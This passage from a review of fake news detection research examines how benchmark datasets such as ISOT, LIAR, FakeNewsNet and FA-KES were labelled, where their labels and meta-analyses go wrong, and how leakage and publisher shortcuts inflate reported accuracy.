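GossipCop does not link to its sources, so the program relied on searches for all celebrity news. GossipCop's headlines state the correction, for example that an actress was NOT wearing a certain engagement ring. The program removed the negative words, searched for the rest of the headline and labelled the article it found as fake, even if it was a different article about the same couple. GossipCop scores stories from 0 to 10, and Shu and colleagues counted those below 5 as fake. About 90% of the stories fell below 5, so they had to find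 real news elsewhere, and they labelled everything from the entertainment site E! Online as real. The GossipCop half therefore has individual labels for its fake articles and publisher-wide labels for its real ones.

Journalists on the PHEME project labelled its dataset. They followed nine news events as they unfolded and picked out 330 rumour threads with 4,842 tweets (Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues, 2016, *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*). If a tweet settled whether a rumour was true or false, they marked that tweet, but many rumours remained unverified. The version in *DeepFND*, a paper on an ensemble detector, has one folder of rumours and one of non-rumours, so a detector trained to separate them learns to recognise rumours, some of which were true.

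Researchers usually cite *Detect Rumors in Microblog Posts Using Propagation Structure via Kernel Learning* (Ma, Gao and Wong, 2017) for the Twitter15 and Twitter16 datasets. In these datasets and in PHEME, every post about an event gets the event's verdict, so there are far fewer independent verdicts than posts. Wu and Hooi (2022) point out in *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks* that many of these posts are nearly identical.

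### The publisher's reputation

ISOT is the best-known dataset with publisher-level labels. According to *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection* (2026), its 21,417 real articles come from Reuters and its 23,481 fake ones from sites that PolitiFact and Wikipedia had flagged as unreliable. The ISOT research lab at the University of Victoria says the real articles came from "different legitimate news sites", but Hoy also names only Reuters. Nobody checked the articles one by one, so "real" in ISOT means that Reuters published the article.

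Many studies get their data from Kaggle, a website where people share datasets and compete to build the best model. Its "Fake News" set comes from a competition, and the labels are explained only as 1 for "unreliable" and 0 for "reliable" in the field list on GitHub's *fake news* page. "Getting Real About Fake News" consists of posts from 244 websites on the list of BS Detector, a browser extension that warned users about dubious sites. Its compiler gave the label "bs" to every site the extension had left unlabeled. In the description, reproduced on Baselight's *Getting Real About Fake News* page, the compiler disclaims any authority on fake news and says the labels are not the truth.

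"Getting Real About Fake News" contains no real news, so researchers have to add some from another source, and the same articles end up in datasets with different names. Hoy thinks the fake half of George McIntire's popular dataset probably comes from "Getting Real About Fake News". McIntire's dataset is also one of the four that make up WELFake, which has 72,134 articles. Another Kaggle dataset, "Fake and Real News", is a redistribution of ISOT, as Verma notes, though Hoy's table lists the two separately. Because these datasets overlap, good results on several of them are weaker confirmation than they appear to be.

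NELA-GT is a series of much larger collections. *NELA-GT-2018* (Nørregaard, Horne and Adali, 2019) contains nearly everything that 194 outlets published in their news feeds over ten months. Its ratings of the outlets come from eight organisations with very different methods. NewsGuard employs trained journalists who award up to 100 points for credibility and transparency. The Pew Research Center surveyed which outlets liberals and conservatives trust. Wikipedia has a list of fake news sites that its volunteers edit. Forty of the outlets had no rating. The last edition, *NELA-GT-2022* (2022), contains 1,778,361 articles from 361 outlets and uses only the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that volunteers run.

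The main argument for publisher-level labels is that they save expert time. Checking an article takes an expert hours, and many algorithms need thousands of examples. Rating one outlet labels all its past and future articles, so the training data can keep up with the news. Nørregaard and colleagues also argue that the labels cover misleading news that fact-checkers would miss. Propaganda can mislead by selection and framing without containing a false sentence, and most articles from unreliable sites never attract enough attention for anyone to check them.

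Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024), in *Yesterday's News*, add that a large enough set of outlets resembles what people encounter online, including opinion and speculation. They assume only that an article from a reliable outlet is more likely to be accurate than one from an unreliable outlet. That is enough for rating publishers, because errors on single articles largely average out. Verhoeven and colleagues argue that it is also enough for comparing how well detectors handle unfamiliar news.

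Publisher-level labels are not enough to measure whether a detector can tell true articles from false ones, because an outlet's record does not settle whether a single story is true. Suppose a dataset labels 500 articles from reliable outlets as real and 500 from unreliable outlets as fake, but all of the first group and 200 of the second are accurate. A perfect judge of truth would disagree with 200 labels and score 80%, while a program that ignored the content and recognised the outlets would score 100%. Hoy and Koulouri (2025), in *An Exploration of Features to Improve the Generalisability of Fake News Detection*, attribute much of the poor performance of word-based detectors on other datasets to publisher-level labels.

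The risk that a detector memorises publishers is greatest when there are few of them, as with the real articles in ISOT. The 432 fake articles in the PolitiFact part of FakeNewsNet come from 301 publishers, so a detector would gain little from memorising the publishers.

### Crowds and automatic rules

*FA-KES*, a dataset about the Syrian war, labels articles without relying on fact-checkers or the reputations of outlets. Abu Salem, Al Feel and colleagues (2019) collected articles about major attacks from 15 outlets, including Reuters, the Syrian state agency SANA and Russia's Sputnik. Three paid workers read each article and answered eight simple questions, such as where the attack took place, how many civilians died and whom the article blamed. A program then matched the answers with the closest event in the records of the Violations Documentation Center, an organisation that documents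 deaths in the war, and a clustering algorithm divided the articles into a group that fitted the records well and one that did not. The dataset labels the 426 articles in the first group "true" and the 378 in the second "fake".

The workers only extracted facts, so they didn't need the expertise that judging credibility requires. Their agreement was perfect on the month and year of an event and moderate on the number of children killed. "Fake" here means that an article doesn't match the records, so the labels are only as accurate as the records. An honest report written on the day of an attack, when the death toll was still rising, could be labeled fake.

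Fakeddit contains more than a million posts from Reddit, a site made up of themed forums called subreddits. In *r/Fakeddit*, Nakamura, Levy and Wang (2019) gave each of 22 subreddits a single label and applied it to all its posts. Posts from a forum for interesting photographs count as true, and posts from a forum for articles by the satirical newspaper *The Onion* count as fake. Pictures from a forum where hobbyists edit photographs for fun also count as fake, although they deceive nobody there. Nakamura and colleagues dropped posts that Reddit's users had scored below 1, then read ten random posts from each subreddit and discarded the subreddit if any of the ten did not fit its theme. Ten posts is a small sample of a forum with tens of thousands, and the check did not test whether the posts were true.

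Detectors for Chinese news mostly use posts from Weibo, a platform similar to Twitter. *Detecting Rumors from Microblogs with Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Ma, Gao and colleagues, introduced a set of 2,313 rumours and 2,351 other events, with about 3.8 million posts. A second Weibo dataset contains pictures as well as text. According to *DeepFND*, the real items in this dataset come from the state news agency Xinhua and the fake ones from Weibo's official system for debunking rumours. The Chinese authorities and a company they regulate therefore decided which items counted as real or fake. Verhoeven and colleagues note that both datasets depend on users to report suspicious posts and on lay volunteers to check them.

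### How well labellers agree

Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of items on which two labellers agree, and pₑ is the share expected if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

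Abu Salem and colleagues had a media researcher on their team assess 50 of their articles by the reputation of the source and by how well the article attributed its information. Agreement with the database labels, measured by kappa, was 0.43. If both sets of labels were split about evenly, chance agreement would be 50%, so the two methods agreed on about 72% of the articles and differed on about 14 of the 50. The sample is small and covers one unusual subject, but it allows a direct comparison between judging articles by reputation and checking their facts. Abu Salem and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the nature of war reporting, where an article can look credible and still distort a casualty figure.

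For LIAR, Wang drew 200 statements, reviewed PolitiFact's reports on a sample of them, and agreed with the verdicts at a kappa of 0.82. Because Wang could read the editors' reasoning, this shows that the verdicts were well argued, but not how often an independent checker would have chosen the same one of six grades. For Fakeddit, two researchers on Nakamura's team sorted 150 posts into six categories, such as satire and manipulated content, and agreed at a kappa of 0.54. This measures their agreement with each other, not with the automatic labels, and would probably have been higher if they had only chosen between true and fake.

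NELA-GT's labels had so many errors and inconsistencies between editions that Verhoeven and colleagues discarded them. They went back to Media Bias/Fact Check for new labels, since its ratings agree well with those of professional fact-checkers. They also found that the original data had attributed many articles to the wrong publisher. About 22% of the articles they relabelled were duplicates. After removing these and unreadable texts, they had lost 43% of all the articles they had downloaded.

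A label can also be right for the original item but wrong for the text in the dataset. Thibault and colleagues describe a true statement that PolitiFact rated false because it accompanied a fake video. The dataset contains only the statement. To find out how common such cases are, two experts read the reasons a language model with web search gave for verdicts that contradicted the labels. They judged the reasoning valid in 55 of 100 cases from LIAR-New, a later set of PolitiFact claims, and in 38 of 100 from FEVER, a set of claims about Wikipedia. For the FEVER claim "Vietnam is a place", the model's objection was that Vietnam is a country.

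A system that contradicts 30% of the labels has an accuracy of 70%, but if 55% of those contradictions are defensible, its share of defensible answers is about 16 points higher. This correction is also uncertain, because the experts agreed on only 60% of the LIAR-New cases before discussing them.

### Which stories get into a dataset

Fact-checkers choose stories that are suspicious, popular and possible to check. Datasets built from their verdicts therefore contain mostly fake items and leave out opinion and speculation, which are common online. Nørregaard and colleagues criticise the dependence on social media attention in particular. Their example is the Drudge Report, an influential US site with a mixed record. Only 4% of its visits came through social media links, so a dataset of widely shared stories would largely miss it.

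Compilers then usually add real items until the two classes are about equal. *The Paradigm Shift* (2026), a survey of detectors for text and images, gives the example of the collection behind Twitter15, which began with 2,299 stories from the rumour-tracking sites Snopes and Emergent. Screening left 446 false items and 94 true ones, but the final collection has 421 of each, so most of the true events must have come from elsewhere. Wu and Hooi say such mergers are one reason detectors score too well on these datasets, because knowing where an item came from can help a detector guess its label.

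Balancing real and fake articles helps because an algorithm trained on few fakes learns little about them, and because accuracy is easier to interpret when guessing gives 50%. The two classes in Kaggle's "Fake News" differ by only 26 articles. The GossipCop half of FakeNewsNet is an exception, with 24% fake articles, but that share depends on how many articles the compilers took from E! Online rather than on how common fake celebrity news is.

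The datasets are also narrow in subject and language. ISOT, both Kaggle sets in the table and an early part of FakeNewsNet all centre on the 2016 US election or the months around it, and every dataset in the table except Weibo is wholly or mostly in English. Abu Salem and colleagues built FA-KES because existing datasets covered little besides US politics, entertainment and satire. They argue that a typical fake in war reporting is an otherwise accurate report with the wrong death toll or culprit, and a detector trained on fabricated election stories has few such examples to learn from.

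### How datasets decay

Twitter's rules did not allow researchers to republish tweets in bulk, and news articles are under copyright. FakeNewsNet therefore consists of lists of links and tweet IDs, along with a program that downloads the content, according to the project's description, a copy of which is on Ecosyste.ms. Anything that users, platforms or publishers have since deleted is missing from the download.

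*Credulous Users and Fake News* (2020) measured the losses from FakeNewsNet less than two years after the dataset appeared. Of the 165,356 tweets about fake political stories, 141,421 (86%) could still be retrieved, and the share was the same for real stories. But the researchers could find tweets for only 407 real political stories, while the original dataset has 624. A year later, *Knowledge Enhanced Multi-modal Fake News Detection* (2021) reported that many articles, especially fake ones, were no longer available, and gave this as a reason its FakeNewsNet scores were lower than an earlier paper's. Studies that name the same dataset may have used different articles, so differences of a few points between their detectors may come from the data.

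In 2023 Twitter, now X, ended the free data access that researchers had relied on. Thibault and colleagues had to leave seven tweet datasets out of their tests because the company's limits prevented them from retrieving the data. Datasets that come as complete files, such as ISOT, don't lose items, but their stories still become dated.

Lists of unreliable publishers also go out of date. OpenSources, one of the eight sources for NELA-GT-2018, had not been updated in two years, and many of the sites on it no longer existed.

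Hoy found that 23% of the studies did not disclose their dataset, mostly because the researchers had made their own and not shared it, and that 45% did not adequately describe what their data contained.

### Newer datasets and an audit of the field

Recent datasets cover newer news and add content that older ones lack. TruthSeeker, which the University of New Brunswick released in 2023, has more than 180,000 tweets about 700 real and 700 fake items from PolitiFact, or about 130 tweets per verdict. *Rethinking Multimodal Fake News Detection in the Generative AI Era* (2026) introduces Weibo26, which includes AI-generated posts and tests whether a detector can recognise them as well as judge whether they are true. The paper also uses five older datasets, which first had to be cleaned of dead links, corrupt images and missing text. *Many Ways to Be Fake* (2026) uses language models to write articles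 based on 2,000 true and 2,000 false claims from Snopes. Its verdicts are recent, but the selection still depends on one fact-checker and the classes are still balanced by design.

Thibault and colleagues carried out the most comprehensive audit, cataloguing 75 datasets and examining 45 of them closely. They tested whether a few common words could predict the labels, whether dates could, and whether at least three-quarters of the items could be checked at all. LIAR failed the last test even on the assumption that the detector can search the web. ISOT passed that test but failed the other two. Of the nine article datasets, only FA-KES passed all three. However, the tests do not cover whether the labels are correct, and FA-KES's labels agreed with an expert's at a kappa of just 0.43.

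Thibault and colleagues recommend that researchers read at least 25 items that their detector got right and 25 that it got wrong, and publish them with the results. They estimate that this alone would have exposed the problems with uncheckable claims and misleading labels in most of the datasets they examined.

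## Which factors explain why some studies report higher accuracy than others?

The 153 published accuracies that Pittman (2025) collected from 40 studies in *Truth in Text* range from 23.3% to 99.9%. The studies differed in datasets, features, algorithms, number of classes, amount of training data and effort spent on tuning. Researchers also choose which metric to report and which results to publish. Reviews and meta-analyses try to separate these influences by averaging the results of many studies, while controlled comparisons do so by running the same detectors on several datasets under the same conditions. The two approaches often lead to different conclusions about which methods are best, and the controlled comparisons are the better evidence.

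### Why averages over published studies cannot rank methods

Hoy averaged the accuracies in the studies from the systematic review by feature and by algorithm. The averages by feature were 88% for bag of words (plain word counts), 86% for static embeddings such as Word2Vec, 85% for contextual embeddings such as BERT's, 84% for TF-IDF and 78% for measures of writing style. The averages by algorithm were 91% for LSTMs, 86% for transformers, 85% for support vector machines and 83% for logistic regression. Nearest neighbours, which gives an article the label of the most similar training articles, had the lowest average, 72%.

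These averages don't rank the methods fairly, because each comes from a different set of datasets. Suppose method A scores 99% on ISOT and 64% on LIAR, and method B scores two points lower on each. If three studies of A use LIAR and one uses ISOT, while the reverse is true for B, A averages 72.75% and B averages 88.25%, so A looks 15.5 points worse despite being better on both datasets.

Hoy's table probably contains an example of this. Term frequency, which counts words and adjusts for article length, averages 92% accuracy, and TF-IDF, which also gives rare words more weight, averages 84%. The extra weighting is unlikely to lower accuracy by eight points. Term frequency had been tested on only three datasets and TF-IDF on 19, so the difference more likely comes from which three datasets those were. Hoy also warns against drawing conclusions about features tested on few datasets.

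Hoy concludes that the choice of features matters more than the choice of algorithm, because median accuracy varies more between features. The mean accuracies in the same tables do not support this, because they vary about as much between the 15 groups of features (a standard deviation of 4.4 points) as between the 20 algorithms (4.5 points).

The averages also favour newer methods. Researchers probably give LSTMs more attention than logistic regression, which mostly serves as a baseline. When a study reported several versions of a model with different settings, Hoy kept the best result, which raises the averages of the models that researchers tuned the most. About 98% of the studies tested their detectors only with a held-out test or cross-validation within one dataset, so the averages describe performance on data similar to the detectors' training data.

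### A meta-analysis that measured the size of the datasets

Thompson and colleagues (2022) statistically combined the results of 125 studies in *A Systematic Literature Review and Meta-Analysis of Studies on Online Fake News Detection* and found a strong negative correlation between sample size and accuracy. Taken at face value, this means that detectors do worse on larger datasets and that many high accuracies come from small samples.

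But the correlation follows from the way the effect size was calculated. The printed values equal

effect size = ln(accuracy / sample size)

so a larger sample lowers the effect size even if the accuracy stays the same. Three of the studies show this:

| Accuracy | Sample size | Printed effect size | ln(accuracy / sample size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 4,561 | −8.713 | −8.713 |
| 98.8% | 10,000 | −9.222 | −9.222 |
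| 92.5% | 100,000 | −11.591 | −11.591 |

The detector with 75% accuracy has the highest effect size of the three because its sample is the smallest. Raising accuracy from 50% to 100% would increase an effect size by only 0.69, whereas increasing the sample from 1,000 to 100,000 items would lower it by 4.6.

The likely cause is an input error. A common effect size for proportions is ln(x/n), where x is the number of successes and n the number of trials. For 75% accuracy on 4,561 items, x is about 3,421 and the effect size is ln(0.75) = −0.288. Entering 0.75 as x instead gives the printed value of −8.713, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.016%.

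The other results have the same problem. The pooled value mostly reflects the average logarithm of the sample sizes, so it cannot be converted into a typical accuracy. Thompson and colleagues also report substantial heterogeneity, meaning that the studies differ more than chance would explain, and name sample size as a major contributor. This would be expected if the effect size consists mainly of the sample size.

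Their test found only trivial publication bias, the tendency for studies with good results to get published more often. Such tests typically measure the relationship between a study's result and its precision, which depends largely on its sample size. Here the result also depends largely on sample size, so the test cannot show whether researchers left weak results unpublished. The data on each study's accuracy and sample size may still be useful if someone redoes the analysis.

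### 153 accuracies and an arithmetic error

Pittman's 153 accuracies come from nine earlier reviews, more than a third of them from a single review, and cover 37 datasets. They have a mean of 78.19%, a median of 82.36% and a standard deviation of 17.7 points. Forty-five are above 90%, and 14 are 50% or lower. Pittman did not weight them by sample size because many studies did not report theirs, so a test on 100 items counts as much as one on 100,000. The bibliography also lists several papers on fake product reviews, so some of the accuracies may be for detecting those rather than fake news.

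To find out whether the type of model matters, Pittman used an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the differences inside them. The result was F = 0.204 with p = 0.997, and Pittman concluded that no approach outperformed the others. F is the ratio of two averages:

F = (between-group sum of squares / its degrees of freedom) / (within-group sum of squares / its degrees of freedom)

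In Pittman's table, the sum of squares, which adds up squared distances from a mean, is 355.378 between groups and 2,366.793 within them. The degrees of freedom, which depend on the number of groups and values, are 11 and 141. Dividing each sum by its degrees of freedom gives 32.31 and 16.79, so their ratio, F, is about 1.92, not 0.204. The corresponding p is about 0.04, which most researchers would call a significant difference.

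The sums of squares are also questionable. For 153 values with a standard deviation of 17.668 points, the total should be about 47,400 (152 × 17.668²), but the table's total is 2,722. If the accuracies were entered as fractions, the total should be about 4.7, which does not match either.

By a rough calculation from Pittman's summary of each model type, model type accounts for about 18% of the variance, whereas grouping the values at random would account for about 11%. The number of values in each group can be estimated from its standard deviation and confidence interval. For support vector machines, the standard deviation is 0.204 and the interval extends 0.103 to either side of the mean, so there are about (1.96 × 0.204 / 0.103)² ≈ 15 values. The same calculation for all 15 named types gives about 129 values in total. An analysis of variance based on these group sizes and the reported means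 and standard deviations gives an F of about 1.8.

Both calculations suggest that model type has a small influence. The p-values are unreliable because they assume independent values, and many of the accuracies come from the same study and dataset. Still, accuracy clearly varies widely within each model type. Support vector machines range from 25.5% to 99.9%, and LSTMs from 23.3% to 99.0%. Pittman recorded which dataset each accuracy came from but did not group the values by dataset, which would have been more informative.

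### The same models on the same data

Controlled comparisons give every model the same training and test items, which avoids the main weakness of these averages. In *A comprehensive Benchmark for fake news detection*, Galli, Masciari and colleagues (2022) tested ten classical classifiers and four neural networks on a two-class version of LIAR and on the PolitiFact half of FakeNewsNet, at first with basic settings. The table compares their results with the averages from the two reviews.

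| Algorithm | Mean in Hoy | Mean in Pittman | LIAR, Galli and colleagues | PolitiFact, Galli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 91% | 85% | 58.6% | 51.1% |
| Convolutional network | 89% | 79% | 53.6% | 54.0% |
| Hierarchical attention network | 87% | 95% | 55.7% | 44.8% |
| Transformer | 86% | 78% | 61.9% | 58.8% |
| Support vector machine | 85% | 71% | 60.0% | 55.6% |
| Logistic regression | 83% | 67% | 62.7% | 59.6% |
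| Naive Bayes | 81% | 74% | 60.4% | 57.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 72% | 68% | 56.3% | 53.3% |

Hierarchical attention networks, which weigh the words in each sentence and then the sentences in the article, have the highest average accuracy in Pittman's sample. But the convolutional version that Galli and colleagues tested came last on PolitiFact, scoring worse than guessing would. Logistic regression, which is near the bottom in both reviews, was the best of their eight models on both datasets.

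The table isn't entirely fair to the neural networks, because the basic settings limited their input to 100 tokens, while the average PolitiFact article has 1,459 words. But LIAR statements fit within that limit, and logistic regression did better on those too.

LSTMs average five points more than transformers in Hoy's review and seven points more than BERT-type models in Pittman's, but they score lower in direct comparisons. Galli and colleagues found that BERT beat the LSTM by 3.3 points on LIAR and 7.7 points on PolitiFact. *A Benchmark Study of Machine Learning Models for Online Fake News Detection* (Khan, Khondaker and colleagues, 2019) compared 19 models on three datasets, and pre-trained models did best overall. On the largest dataset, 79,548 articles that the team had assembled from several sources, naive Bayes reached 93%, the best LSTMs 95% and RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT,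 96%.

Even this order does not always hold. *How Good Are SOTA Fake News Detectors?* (2023), which trained models only on headlines and single statements, found that neural networks tended to score higher on data like their training data, but it did not identify any model as clearly best in all tests.

### How much the dataset matters

Changing the dataset affects accuracy much more than changing the model does. *Dac-Fake* (2025) describes a comparison of four classifiers in which a support vector machine had the highest accuracy on all three datasets, with 61% on LIAR, 97% on fake job advertisements and 96% on a collection of fake news. Accuracy for the same type of classifier varied by 36 points across datasets. The table compares this difference with the effect of changing the model.

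| What changes | What stays the same | Range of accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset (three) | Support vector machine | 61–97% | 36 points |
| Classical classifier (ten) | LIAR, two classes | 56.2–62.7% | 6.5 points |
| Classical classifier (ten) | PolitiFact | 53.3–59.6% | 6.3 points |
| Neural network (four) | LIAR, two classes | 53.6–61.9% | 8.3 points |
| Neural network (four) | PolitiFact | 44.8–58.8% | 14 points |
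| Best model of each kind (three) | Khan and colleagues' corpus | 93–96% | 3 points |

The choice of dataset can change accuracy by roughly 30 to 40 points, and the choice among reasonable models by roughly 3 to 15. The effect of the dataset depends on which ones are compared. The ten classical classifiers averaged 59.4% on LIAR and 56.1% on PolitiFact, a difference of only 3.3 points, even though LIAR has one-sentence statements and PolitiFact has long articles. Both datasets take their labels from the same fact-checking website. In the corpus of Khan and colleagues, by contrast, the fake news comes from sites such as *The Onion* and Natural News, and the real news from outlets such as *The New York Times*. This suggests that how a dataset was labelled matters more than the length of its texts, although the PolitiFact data may also be too small to train a good detector.

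Bozarth and Budak, in *Toward a Better Performance Evaluation Framework for Fake News Classification*, also found that the same classifiers' performance varied considerably with the dataset and how they were evaluated. The most recent comparison, *An Experimental Comparison of the Most Popular Approaches to Fake News Detection* by Dell’Oglio, Bondielli and colleagues (2026), covers 12 approaches and ten datasets. It merges all labels into "real" and "fake", so the number of classes can't explain differences between the datasets, but their different definitions of "fake" still could.

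### The number of classes

Accuracy usually falls as the number of possible labels rises, because there are more ways to be wrong. When Wang introduced LIAR, models had to assign each statement one of PolitiFact's six grades. A convolutional network reached 27.0%, a support vector machine 25.5% and a bidirectional LSTM 23.3%. These are also the lowest accuracies for the three model types in Pittman's sample, so the bottom of the range is at least partly due to a harder task rather than worse detectors.

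Always choosing the most common of the six grades gives about 21% accuracy on LIAR, so the support vector machine beat this baseline by about five points. Galli and colleagues got 60.0% from the same type of classifier with two classes. Their test set was 54.2% real, so this was about six points better than always answering "real". Accuracy more than doubled, but the classifier's margin over the baseline barely grew.

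Reducing LIAR's six grades to two classes closes about 35 of the roughly 74 points between the 25.5% accuracy reported on LIAR and the 99% that studies regularly report on ISOT. The remaining 39 points are far more than any change of algorithm produced in the controlled comparisons. One possible explanation is leakage, since every real article in ISOT comes from a single news agency.

Accuracy on LIAR also depends on where researchers divide its six grades into real and fake. Khan and colleagues counted "half true" and better as real, which gives 7,134 real statements and 5,657 fake ones. The same division makes 56.35% of the standard test set real, which is the baseline Verma uses. If researchers counted the roughly 2,600 "half true" statements as fake instead, about 65% of LIAR would be fake, and a program that always answered "fake" would score higher than any detector Galli and colleagues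 tested on LIAR.

### Sample size

More training items usually make a detector more accurate, up to a point. In tests by Khan and colleagues, naive Bayes reached 65% accuracy with only 500 training articles, 28 percentage points less than with their whole corpus. With the same 500 articles, RoBERTa exceeded 90%, while every classical model and every neural network without pre-training stayed below 80%.

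The choice of model matters much more when data is scarce. The gap between RoBERTa and naive Bayes was over 25 points with 500 articles but three points with the full corpus. Hoy suggests that transformers have a modest average because fake news datasets are too small to fine-tune them well. The experiments by Khan and colleagues weaken this explanation, since pre-trained transformers had their greatest advantage on small datasets.

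More test items don't make a detector better, but they make its measured accuracy more precise. If a detector's true accuracy is p and the test set has n items, drawn independently, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For a detector that is right 80% of the time, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 2.8 points with 200 test items and 0.4 points with 10,000. About 95% of measurements fall within two standard errors of the true value, so on the smaller test set this detector could easily score anywhere from 74% to 86%. The PolitiFact data that Galli and colleagues used has 801 articles, so a typical 20% test set would contain only 160. With so few articles, a three-point difference between two detectors would not show which is better.

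### Tuning and choosing the best version

Tuning means adjusting the settings that researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate or the strength of the penalty on large weights. In tests by Galli and colleagues, tuning only slightly improved models that already worked. Logistic regression's accuracy rose from 62.7% to 63.5% on LIAR and from 59.6% to 62.1% on PolitiFact, while BERT's rose from 61.9% to 63.0% and from 58.8% to 62.7%. After tuning, the two models were within a percentage point of each other on both datasets, even though BERT had taken almost nine minutes to train on LIAR with the basic settings and logistic regression less than a second.

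Redesigning a network can have a much larger effect. Galli and colleagues also trained convolutional networks on pictures from the PHEME posts. Their first design reached 51.2% accuracy, slightly less than always choosing the larger class would. Changing the optimizer and the output function raised this to 62.3%, adding two layers raised it to 74.5%, and using smaller filters raised it to 75.8%. Two papers that both report the accuracy of "a convolutional network" may therefore differ by about 25 points because of design choices that a summary of the field leaves out. It is less clear what the network learned, because each picture was given its post's label, and that label doesn't show whether anyone had altered the picture.

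Researchers who test many versions of a detector and report the best score also get a higher accuracy by luck. Suppose they test ten versions, each with a true accuracy of 80%, on 200 items. If the errors are independent, the best version will score about 84.4% on average, 1.5 standard errors above its true accuracy. With 10,000 test items, it would score about 80.6%. In practice, the gain is smaller because all versions use the same test items and make many of the same mistakes. Choosing the version on the validation set avoids the problem.

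### Choice of metric

A study can also look better or worse depending on which metric it emphasizes. In the first round of tests by Galli and colleagues on LIAR, naive Bayes had a higher F1 than logistic regression (70.4% versus 68.4%), but its accuracy was 2.3 points lower.

The F1 scores look higher than the accuracies mainly because of which class the researchers treated as positive. For the classical models, the counts of true and false positives show that it was real statements, the larger class. Always answering "real" would give an F1 of 70.3% on that test set, and the best logistic regression after tuning reached 70.2%. Its F1 was therefore no better than this baseline, but its accuracy of 63.5% was nine points above the baseline's.

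Some published scores are also wrong. Galli and colleagues report the same F1 for BERT, 62.8%, on both datasets, before and after tuning. But the tuned version's precision on PolitiFact is 61.3% and its recall is 50.6%. F1 always lies between the two, and here it should be 55.4%. Reviews that copy such F1 scores would repeat the error, so it is worth recalculating F1 whenever a paper also reports precision and recall.

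### Publishing only good results

Researchers may be less likely to write up a detector that scores 65%, and journals less likely to accept it, when earlier papers report 95%. The average published accuracy would then be higher than the average for all detectors built. Pittman concedes that this may have inflated the mean of 78.19%, and recommends statistical tests for an excess of small studies with high results.

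None of these reviewers has measured how large the effect is. The test by Thompson and colleagues can't measure it, for the reasons above, and the tests Pittman recommends would need sample sizes, which many studies don't report. Pittman's tests would also be hard to interpret, because they assume that studies estimate roughly the same quantity, so that an unusual pattern among the small ones suggests missing results. In this field, a small study may have a high accuracy because the researchers didn't report failed attempts or because they used an easy dataset.

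The way papers summarize earlier work is indirect evidence that dataset choice affects reported accuracy. *Dac-Fake* lists a single accuracy for each earlier study in a table, such as 95.49% for a combination of classifiers on FakeNewsNet and George McIntire's dataset, and 98.36% for a deep convolutional network on a Kaggle dataset described there as having "many impurities". Researchers who propose a new detector have an incentive to match such numbers, and they can do so more effectively by choosing an easy dataset than by improving the algorithm.

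## How much of a high score comes from flaws in the data and the test?

A detector can score well on a held-out test because of how researchers collected and split the data, even if it has learned little about telling fake news from real. To measure how much a flaw adds to a score, researchers remove it and test again. Scores have dropped by about one point to more than fifty, depending on the dataset and the flaw. The most detailed audit covers ISOT.

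### Leakage and shortcuts

Leakage is information in the training or test data that reveals the label and would be absent in real use. Some of it comes from the dataset itself, such as a column that the compilers filled in differently for fake and real articles. Some comes from the way researchers divide the data. If one copy of an article is in the training set and another is in the test set, the detector can reproduce the label from training.

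A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in one dataset but has nothing to do with whether an article is true, such as a news agency's name at the top of every real article. Researchers can often fix leakage by deleting a column or a duplicate, but a shortcut may involve the articles' whole vocabulary.

Detectors learn shortcuts because the fitting algorithm is only designed to reduce errors on the training labels. Verma divides an article into content that bears on its truth and a "provenance signature", the traces its publisher leaves in style and formatting. In ISOT, the real and fake articles come from different publishers, so a rule that recognises publishers fits the labels as well as a rule that recognises falsehood would, and the algorithm learns whichever is easier. For the two rules to predict different labels, the dataset would need publishers with both true and false articles,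 and adding more articles from the same publishers would not help.

### Three giveaways in ISOT

Verma kept the detector fixed, a logistic regression on TF-IDF features, and changed only the data. The version of ISOT on Kaggle has a subject field for each article. Its value is always "politicsNews" or "worldnews" for real articles and one of six other values, such as "left-news" or "Middle-east", for fake ones. A classifier that saw only this field reached an F1 of 1.000. Any study that included the subject among its features therefore gave the detector the correct labels.

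The text itself also helps identify the real articles, because Reuters reports usually open with a city and the agency's name in brackets. The name appears in 99.2% of real articles and 0.04% of fake ones. ISOT also has thousands of duplicates, most of them in the fake half. When Verma split the data into training and test sets without removing them, 1,739 of the 8,978 test articles (19.4%) were word-for-word copies of training articles.

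| What the detector saw | F1 |
|---|---|
| Subject field only | 1.0000 |
| Title and text, nothing removed | 0.9935 |
| Title and text, without duplicates | 0.9865 |
| Title and text, without the agency's name | 0.9886 |
| Title and text, without either | 0.9814 |

Removing all three giveaways lowered F1 by only 1.21 points. Studies that ignored the duplicates and the agency's name therefore overstated their results only slightly, but 0.98 is still implausibly high for a program that cannot check facts. To rule out an error in the test program, Verma also shuffled the labels and ran everything again. The AUC was 0.497, about what guessing would give.

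### Why the remaining signal looks like house style

Verma then examined what the detector was still using. Trained on only 543 articles, 2% of the training set, it reached an F1 of 0.933. The F1 fell to 0.870 with 271 articles and 0.680 with 135. Learning to weigh evidence would probably take far more examples.

The signal also did not depend on a few words. Verma ranked single words by the size of their weights and deleted the strongest from the vocabulary, along with every word pair that contained them. F1 fell to 0.976 after deleting ten words, 0.960 after 100, and 0.926 after 1,000. Nine versions of the features, with vocabularies from 5,000 to 175,406 terms, all scored between 0.977 and 0.984, and the smallest vocabulary scored best. A model given only the headline scored 0.927.

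These results fit a difference in house style, meaning the habits of an organisation's editors and publishing software. These habits affect nearly every sentence. An agency reporter attributes each statement, names the weekday and avoids addressing the reader, while a partisan website embeds videos and credits its pictures. Deleting "said" leaves the other habits in place, which is why Verma concludes that filtering out words cannot clean ISOT.

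The deletion test and the small training sets do not prove on their own that high scores come from flaws in the data, because real differences in language between false and true articles would also be easy to learn and spread over many words. Better evidence comes from tests on articles that differ from the training data, and from the words with the highest weights, which are conventions of newswires and websites.

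### ISOT detectors on other subjects and later dates

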